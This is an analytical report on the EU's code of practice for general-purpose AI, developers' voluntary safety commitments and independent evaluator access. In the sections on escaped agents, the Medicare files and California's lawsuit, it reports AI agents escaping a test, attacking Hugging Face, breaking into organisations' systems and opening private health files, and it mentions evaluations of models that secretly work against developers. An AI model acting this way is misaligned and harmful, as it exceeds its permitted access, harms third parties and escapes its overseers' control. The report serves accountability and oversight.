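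The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, held the first meeting online on 30 September 2024. Participants included model developers, companies that build products on their models, copyright holders, academics and civil society groups. They joined four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance. Systemic risks are large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause.

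The AI Office chose thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Farrell and Emborg (2025) call them the "pen holders". The chairs published three drafts, the second in December 2024 and the third in March 2025. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a European Commission web page from the time, participants could comment at online meetings or in writing within two weeks. Because the code was mainly addressed to model developers, the Commission also invited them to separate workshops with the chairs in each round. The chairs missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 May 2025, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July.

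Experts drafted the code after a consultation, and no participant had a veto. But the developers could refuse to sign it, which gave them leverage nobody else had, because a code without major signatories would have embarrassed the Commission.

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that the Commission could have resisted this pressure. Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Oueslati works for The Future Society, a non-profit. They point out that companies had to obey the Act whether or not they signed the code, and that the Commission could give the code general validity without their signatures. In the bargaining model's terms, the threatened rule was already law. By refusing to sign, the developers could damage the Commission's prestige, which it seems to have cared about, but they couldn't exempt themselves from the rule.

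### What changed between the drafts

The most detailed account of the changes is *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The two groups interviewed participants and obtained confidential lobby papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. The table lists the changes they describe and adds the final text.

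| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | A risk for "potential consideration" | Not one of the four risks every signatory with a highly capable model must assess, but one to consider when looking for others |
| Copyrighted works in datasets obtained from others | Carry out copyright due diligence | Make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information | No separate measure |
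| Models that reproduce copyrighted works | A ban on infringing uses | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards, and terms of service that forbid infringing uses |

Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to move discrimination to the optional list. The chairs moved it in the third draft. Corporate Europe Observatory treats this as a lobbying victory, and the timing supports that view.

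But there was also a legal argument for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, so discrimination arguably doesn't qualify, because fairly weak models can discriminate too. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights organisation CDT, calls this interpretation too narrow and cites a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, that names harmful bias and discrimination among the risks. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties, so both readings are defensible. The chairs could therefore have made the change because they accepted the companies' reasoning, not because they yielded to pressure.

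Several current and former members of the European Parliament also objected. According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" what legislators had agreed, and called this "dangerous" and "undemocratic".

The final text gave the critics part of what they wanted. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. When enforcement began, the Commission listed threats to fundamental rights among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).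 But a developer has much more freedom to conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model than to skip testing for cyberattacks.

The copyright chapter was the most disputed. Companies objected to a duty to investigate datasets they got from others, because they would have to prove they had complied with copyright law. The third draft weakened this duty and the final text dropped it. The European Parliament's research service counts five copyright measures in the final code (EPRS, 2025). Besides the safeguards in the table, signatories must adopt a copyright policy, collect only material they can lawfully access, respect the signals that websites use to refuse collection, and accept complaints from rights holders.

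The final code is firmer than the third draft on copyrighted output, because it requires technical safeguards instead of reasonable efforts. Developers therefore didn't win every change they wanted, and the text didn't get weaker with every draft.

External evaluation also remained in the code. A non-profit employee told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted it, though far less than they resisted the copyright measures. Under the final text, independent evaluators must test the most capable models. A developer is excused if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer looks for a qualified evaluator early and can't find one. The developer first decides whether an exception applies, and the AI Office can then question that decision.

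None of this measures how much influence the companies had overall. Corporate Europe Observatory describes requests that succeeded, which is a biased sample. A systematic study would list every participant's requests, including those the chairs rejected, and compare the success rates of developers, rights holders and civil society. It would also need to identify requests the chairs would have granted anyway. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that industry shaped the code "to a significant extent", but one of the sources it cites is Nemitz and Oueslati's opinion piece, so it isn't fully independent evidence.

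### Who had access to the chairs?

Civil society groups complained about the process even more than about the text. At the large online meetings, participants couldn't unmute themselves or write comments. They submitted questions beforehand through an app, and others voted on which ones the chairs should answer. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and never got one, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. Her organisation published its objections in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

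Developers had their own workshops, where they could talk directly to the chairs. Nearly half of the developers reportedly invited were American companies, 15 in all. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. A participant from the free-speech group Article 19 said the organisers warned them that only minor changes were still possible.

The Commission rejected the charge of favouritism. Its spokesman said that everyone had an equal chance to take part and used "the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). But according to the Commission's own web page, developers had dedicated workshops in addition to the general meetings, which is hard to reconcile with the spokesman's claim.

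It was reasonable to hold these workshops, because the chairs needed to know what tests developers could run and what those tests would cost, and developers speak more freely when their critics are absent. But that doesn't justify failing to tell the others what was discussed. The AI Office had said it was ensuring transparency about the discussions, yet Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said it never sent participants the minutes.

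Nemitz and Oueslati make a more serious accusation: near the end of the negotiations, the Commission met a few leading American companies separately and showed only them the latest text. If so, those companies could seek final changes that nobody else could respond to.

In June 2025, campaigners prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman alleging that private consultancies helping the AI Office had conflicts of interest, according to Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. One consultancy, Wavestone, had been helping Microsoft introduce its AI assistant in French companies. The consultants did not write the code, but insiders said they reviewed or summarised written comments. That role is influential when hundreds of organisations send comments and the chairs have other jobs. A professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties weren't illegal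 and didn't automatically create a conflict of interest, but could be problematic.

The companies complained too. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" the developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobby paper filed in the German parliament's register, objected that "members of civil society" led the working groups. It warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". Other participants did outnumber the developers, as Google said, but the campaigners were right about access, which probably matters more when the chairs don't count votes.

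The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders walked out. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would get even weaker without them. The walkout had less effect than the one from the American facial recognition talks because the code's chairs did not need a consensus.

With so many complaints from both sides, the process can hardly be accused of producing only satisfied participants.

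### Who signed, and why

Three weeks after publication, the Commission and a board of EU governments confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance. Farrell and Emborg list 25 signatories by 14 August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Google also signed, as the title of EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* shows, but it isn't on their list. Many of the other signatories are small companies that don't train the most capable models.

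Google signed but said that parts of the Act and the code could slow Europe's development of AI, citing copyright and the exposure of trade secrets. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign, saying in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. But it had already said in February, before the third draft appeared, that it wouldn't sign. Nemitz and Oueslati describe the February statement as a flat refusal, while Corporate Europe Observatory says Meta's chief lobbyist demanded significant changes first. In either case, Meta's refusal is only weak evidence about the quality of the final text. No Chinese developer had signed by August 2025.

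Signing the code should make a developer's dealings with the Commission easier. Farrell and Emborg explain that the Commission will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, and may reduce a fine because of their commitments. Companies that don't sign may get more requests for information and have to explain their methods in more detail. These modest benefits were apparently enough to persuade companies to sign when they had criticised the drafts and would have to comply with the Act anyway.

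Companies can decline to sign the code, so they don't need to challenge it in court to avoid it. A court is more likely to test its contents if the Commission fines a company that then disputes what the Act required.

### The same words, with new guidance

The code also depends on the Act staying in place. In 2026 legislators postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or later. They did not postpone enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models, on which the code is based.

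Signatories and the AI Office meet in a taskforce to discuss how to apply the code. The German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that at the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, they discussed what developers should do after releasing a model. The AI Office said that evidence of how people use a model can become part of the developer's risk assessment. It also said that developers may rely on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because similar models are already available, only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof.

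The signatories accepted a general text in 2025 and are now learning how the AI Office interprets it. The code's wording hasn't changed, but the marginal-risk guidance could matter a great deal to a developer whose rivals have released dangerous models. Signatories can object early through the taskforce, but it consists of companies and the AI Office, so the civil society groups that commented on the drafts take no part in its discussions of what the code means.

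Even the governance chapter needed explaining. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, examines the commitment that requires developers to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk. It identifies the first measure, which divides responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, as the one that most needs clarification, and provides a checklist. A developer could have filled all four roles in 2025 and still have been unsure whether it had done enough.

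Detailed guidance can make a vague promise easier to enforce, but it can also mean that companies agreed to less in 2025 than their signatures suggested. The reformulated gasoline agreement had a similar weakness, since EPA and the oil industry disagreed about how to interpret what it left out. But the AI Office and the signatories are still meeting, so they can discover their disagreements before anyone goes to court.

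### Missing summaries of training data

The Act requires every developer of general-purpose models, whether or not it signed the code, to publish a summary of the data used to train each model. This is one of the easiest duties for outsiders to check, and the summaries are comparable because developers must use the AI Office's template. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before 2 August 2025.

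Several signatories were slow to comply. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by Open Future, which campaigns for open access to knowledge, found that three companies had signed the code and then released new models without the required summary. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published summaries using the template. Some companies had written a paragraph or two about their training data elsewhere, which is easier and much less informative.

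Compliance had improved by the time enforcement started. By 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission's powers began, the research group AIAL had found 39 public summaries and thought that 20 more models should have one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). On this count, developers had published about two-thirds of the summaries that were due. AIAL said that many developers had submitted theirs recently, which suggests that the approach of enforcement did more to get summaries published than signing the code had a year earlier.

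Some companies that had signed the code were also missing summaries. A personal blog by Maynard, apparently from the summer of 2026, lists Anthropic, Mistral and xAI as developers that had not used the template. Anthropic and Mistral had signed the whole code, while xAI had refused the chapters on transparency and copyright. The blog is a weak source, and some of these companies' older models had another year to comply. But its list is consistent with the earlier reports that signing didn't reliably lead to a published summary.

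The safety commitments are harder to judge from outside. Signatories must write a safety framework, and before releasing a new model they must assess its risks and send the AI Office a report. Outsiders can read what a developer chooses to publish, but only the AI Office sees the full report, and the office itself depends heavily on what the developer tells it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three organisations raised this problem with EU leaders and asked the EU to build its own capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results.

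### The first requests for information

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office used these powers within a month. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

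Some requests concerned safety. The Commission asked developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The requests about evaluators and monitoring correspond closely to commitments in the code, so the answers could eventually show whether signatories are keeping them.

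The Commission also sent requests about copyright to more than 30 companies. It selected companies that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered its informal questions. It did not name them, so outsiders cannot tell how many had signed the code. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that some of the requests went to Chinese companies.

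The Commission can request information without accusing a company of wrongdoing. If the company ignores the request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not replying. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

It is doubtful that the AI Office has enough staff for this work. In 2025, academics, civil society groups and experts who had helped to draft the code said that the units enforcing it needed almost three times as many staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the Commission still faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

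### Escaped agents

The most serious questions concern incidents just before the Commission's new powers began. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Both companies had signed the code's safety chapter, which commits them to assess the risk of cyberattacks and report serious incidents promptly.

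The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in October and sent further questions on 6 November. It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that developers sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

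Her remarks leave unclear whether the companies kept their commitment. A company may have concealed an incident it should have reported, which would be a breach. It may instead have discovered the incident late, which might show that it needs better monitoring, or decided that the duty didn't cover it, which might show that the code needs a clearer definition. No one could tell which happened without the reports and the companies' internal records.

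It is also unclear whether the Act covers the agents' escape, which happened during tests. The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from their development, which seems to include tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagreed about the Act's reach. A company could argue that the exemption lasts until it releases the model being tested. The Commission could answer that the duty to control risks from development would mean little if it began only after development had finished.

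In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported that the Commission had received the replies on 24 November and had not penalised either company.

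### Does signing make a difference?

So far, outsiders can see little difference between signatories and other developers. Signatories have a seat on the taskforce, and the Commission has promised to trust them more. But some published their training-data summaries late, and two signatories are the main subjects of the Commission's questions about safety.

The escaped agents do not show that signing makes developers less careful. OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most capable models and test them for hacking, so they had more opportunity than most companies to cause such incidents. They also disclosed what had happened, whereas a developer that ran fewer tests or kept quiet about them would look safer.

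If signatories later behave better, this could also be a selection effect, because companies that already had safety teams and testing procedures could sign with little extra work. A fair comparison would be whether signatories' practices improved more after July 2025 than those of Meta or the large Chinese developers. The Commission could make part of this comparison with the answers it is collecting, but it has not published them.

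Signing the code does not seem to have spared companies from requests for information, and the Commission did not choose recipients solely on whether they had signed. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission sent the safety requests to only some developers because it had already been in close contact with others. The copyright requests went to companies that had failed to publish or reply. A developer that had not signed but had answered the AI Office's questions might therefore have avoided a request that an unresponsive signatory received.

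The promise of smaller fines is also untested. Its effect would be visible if the Commission fined a signatory and a non-signatory for similar failures and explained how it calculated each fine.

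## Have frontier AI developers kept their commitments to governments, and can outsiders check?

The European Commission can fine a developer that ignores its questions, but governments cannot fine developers for breaking most of the other promises made to them. The most important of these promises are the commitments companies gave the White House in 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, and the White House accord of 29 September 2026. What companies publish suggests that they had kept about half of the 2023 commitments by the end of 2024, though the true share could be higher or lower. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators inside access. Anthropic has largely done so for one evaluator, while OpenAI has given four evaluators much narrower access than its chief executive promised.

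### What the companies promised

The Biden administration negotiated the first set of eight commitments with the companies. Seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to them in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple signed in 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share information about risks with governments and each other, and report publicly on what their models can and can't do (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

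The first seven companies limited their commitments to models more powerful than any then on the market, so the commitments did not apply to a company's next model if it was less powerful than GPT-4. The September 2023 version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Both versions were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

The British and South Korean governments announced the second set of commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable and what it would do as a model approached that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below its own threshold.

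President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the 2026 accord. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. The controls should also prevent models from hacking into other systems.

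No civil society group signed any of these texts or could veto the wording. The texts therefore did not come from a full consensus process, because the people the models might harm had no representative who could refuse the terms. A group with a veto might have insisted on terms specific enough to check.

A company that breaks one of these promises faces little more than embarrassment. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but these promises are so vague that it would struggle to prove deception.

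The accord has since become somewhat more specific. On 3 December 2026 officials met the companies and announced deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company should have an internal team and an external auditor. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its controls, and it "will aim to" have a board committee review its compliance. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no common auditor or single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and method, so two companies could both meet the December deadline with examinations of very different depth.

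### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has an insider threat detection programme. They looked for evidence in documents the 16 companies had themselves published by the end of 2024. A company got a point if its documents showed that it had done what the question asked, and no point otherwise. Two researchers scored every answer separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

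The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent. Apple scored lowest, with 13.3 per cent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

| Commitment, or part of one | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what the models can do | 16 of 16 companies |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 companies |
| Mark or trace AI-generated audio and images | 92.2% on average |
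| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% on average |
| Protect model weights | About 17% on average |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 companies |
| Help citizens understand the technology | None |

The companies did best on promises that required little of them. For example, developers already want customers to know what their models can do. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. The score for marking AI-generated audio and images is somewhat inflated, because companies that don't make models that generate them automatically got full marks. The eight that do averaged 83.9 per cent, still the highest score for any commitment.

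The paper gives two average scores for protecting model weights, 17 per cent in the summary and 22.9 per cent in the results. The lower figure fits the other results. Eleven companies scored nothing on the three questions about weights, and none of the other five satisfied all three, so those five earned at most ten of the 48 possible points, or 21 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each, and if the remaining two companies earned one each, the average is 17 per cent.

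Every question counts equally, so joining the consortium earned a company as many points as letting the government test its models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute direct access to models. That access can be very useful. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the institute's successor found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the user's behalf. The government's testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, then found a way to exploit them that worked about half the time.

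Small differences between companies' scores, such as OpenAI's lead of one point out of 30 over Anthropic, mean little. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, often because the wording was so vague. The gap between groups of companies is much too large for this disagreement to explain. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, took the top six places.

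The early signatories' higher scores probably reflect a selection effect, which could also make signatories of the EU code look better. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the early signatories' business better. If so, high scores reflect what kind of company signed first more than any change that signing caused.

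### What published documents leave out

The scores measure public disclosure. If everything a company publishes is true, its score is roughly the share of promises it has kept multiplied by the share of those for which it has published evidence. A score of 53 per cent could therefore come from a company that kept 80 per cent of its promises and documented two-thirds of those, or from one that kept 53 per cent and documented them all.

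Some companies don't disclose information that would count in their favour. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, one developer said it had used outside organisations to evaluate its model but preferred not to name them. OpenAI named five, including government institutes in the United States and Britain. If the first developer had said nothing, a researcher working from public documents would have had to treat it as if it had commissioned no tests.

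Silence about security is easier to defend, because describing in detail how a company guards its weights could help a thief. The companies also had not promised to publish evidence that they were keeping their commitments, except for the one on public reporting. But Wang and colleagues found that, for each of the three points on weights, at least one company had published enough to earn it, so most of the others could probably disclose more without helping anyone steal their weights.

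Documents can also make a company look better than it is. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that three OpenAI employees said the company had rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date in May. One said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, according to Ayag's *GPT-4o launched with rushed safety tests, OpenAI employees say*. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. The score can't settle this dispute, because it depends on whether the company published evidence of testing, not on how carefully it tested.

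Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. This rule made the scoring more consistent, and the researchers could hardly have weighed everything each company did. But it means that companies may have kept their promises less well than the figure of 53 per cent suggests.

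### The Seoul frameworks

The central promise made in Seoul, to publish a safety framework, is easier to check. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 12 of the 20 signatories published or updated one in 2025, which left eight without a framework months after the deadline.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have reached 52 per cent, so companies could fix much of the weakness by adopting each other's practices. Hardly any company had put a number on the risk it would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which it would stop development.

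These are harsh standards for a young industry, and a low score doesn't show that a company handles risk badly in practice. But the missing thresholds matter because the companies promised them. A developer that commits to stopping when risk becomes intolerable, but never defines "intolerable", can always say that the risk is still tolerable.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, had argued before the deadline that critics should expect this. He compares early safety frameworks to the first version of a software product, which a company releases quickly and then improves. Researchers might need decades to work out rigorous standards, and he thinks the risks may arrive sooner. He would judge companies by how often they revise their frameworks and whether they eventually resolve the questions they leave open. This is sensible advice for a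 company that wants to learn, but it is less reassuring to a government that accepted the framework in place of a law, because the company can also weaken it.

### When a company rewrites its own promise

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on public risk reports, in which the company describes its models' dangers and what it is doing about them, and on published plans for improving its safeguards.

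Anthropic mainly argued that stopping unilaterally would not make the world safer, because less careful developers would carry on and the most careful one would lose its influence over how the technology develops. It also thought that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards in the old policy without help from governments or the rest of the industry.

Critics replied that the pledge was meant for the moment when stopping would be expensive, and it was already well known in 2023 that Anthropic had competitors. Also, if two developers who are level both adopt the new condition and promise to pause only when well ahead, neither has to pause, however dangerous their models become. They could avoid this by each promising to pause if the other does, but each would need a way to check on the other.

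Anthropic is probably right that pausing alone would achieve less than the old policy assumed, and a company that can't keep a promise does better to withdraw it openly than to break it quietly. But the critics are right that governments can no longer count on Anthropic to stop in the situation that most worries them, where several companies are racing and none has adequate safeguards.

Anthropic followed the rules in dropping the pledge, but it is more reasonable to say that the pledge did not last than to call it durable. The Seoul text lets signatories change their approach as the science develops if they explain themselves publicly, which Anthropic did. It did not need the consent of the governments that were the other parties to the commitments. If publishing reasons were enough for a changed pledge to count as durable, a company could rewrite any promise and still pass the test. The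 change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks a company can't keep below its threshold, since that promise made no exception for a company in a close race.

OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. It stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and planned to address this risk through its terms of use and by monitoring users. TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, citing Fortune, also reports that the company might release a model with critical risks if a competitor had already released a similar one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, accused OpenAI of quietly reducing its safety commitments, though he welcomed the effort put into the update. Another safety researcher thought terms of use were a reasonable way to handle disinformation,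 which is hard to test for in advance.

This change shows how quickly a score can become outdated. Wang and colleagues credited only two companies, one of them OpenAI, with testing for all the kinds of risk named in the 2023 commitments, including risks to society. Less than four months after the study's cut-off date, OpenAI stopped testing for a kind of risk that arguably belongs on that list.

A company that drops a pledge to pause may still pause. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next large training run until at least January 2027. Anthropic chose this delay itself, so going ahead with the run would not have been a breach.

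### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The incident was one of several that came to light after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

Although the exact days are unknown, most of the delay came before OpenAI knew what its agent had done, which took between 32 and 91 days. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. The first delay was a failure of monitoring, which could happen to an honest company, but OpenAI controlled how soon it told the government. It may have spent some of that time establishing what had happened, but Australia could have started protecting the people concerned in the meantime.

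For at least a month, OpenAI itself didn't know about the incident, which differs from the usual worry in the bargaining models that a company hides what it knows. A duty to disclose would not have helped during that time, because a company can report only what it has noticed. Better monitoring would have helped, and the signatories of the 2026 accord have since promised it, among other things. The White House commitments of 2023 included sharing information with governments about dangerous capabilities, but they set no deadline for reporting an incident, so it is hard to say that OpenAI broke them by waiting.

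American state officials have stronger means of holding OpenAI to its promises. When the company restructured, state attorneys general secured commitments from it about safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a civil society campaign, argues that these commitments cover the decisions that led to the attack on Hugging Face, such as how to test an unreleased model and how soon to resume after discovering a problem. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is still an allegation, but the lawsuit allows California to seek internal records that OpenAI would not have to show the White House under the accord.

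### Six days at OpenAI

The first outsiders to examine the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI had little time. Two of the three came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and the third came from another safety organisation. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI at first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. The attack had involved more than 17,000 actions, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged in their report have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

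The public still learned much more from the investigation than it would have from a company statement, but the investigation came after the damage and covered only one incident. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company to watch models during development. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access".

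### What METR can see at Anthropic

A month later, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

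This comes close to what Amodei promised, though only for METR. Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Publicity may also have influenced the terms with METR. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

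METR had already dealt with redactions in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. The report begins with a statement that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. This partly solves the problem with scores based on public documents, because readers who can't see the evidence learn that someone independent has, though they have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

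Evaluators can only get this kind of access if companies trust them with secrets. METR (2026) says it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who in the organisation may see the most sensitive material. These precautions weaken the argument that outsiders can't have deep access because they might leak secrets, although companies must trust that METR follows them.

### What four evaluators can see at OpenAI

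OpenAI announced its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. It named four evaluators, each with a separate task. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged material or model design; narrow redactions |
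| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards success | One training run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; selected models; substantive talks only with staff OpenAI has approved, unless it is informed |
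| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; nothing public about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

None of the four has access to Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message each other. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that conversations with employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing." If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about the company would probably hesitate to make contact.

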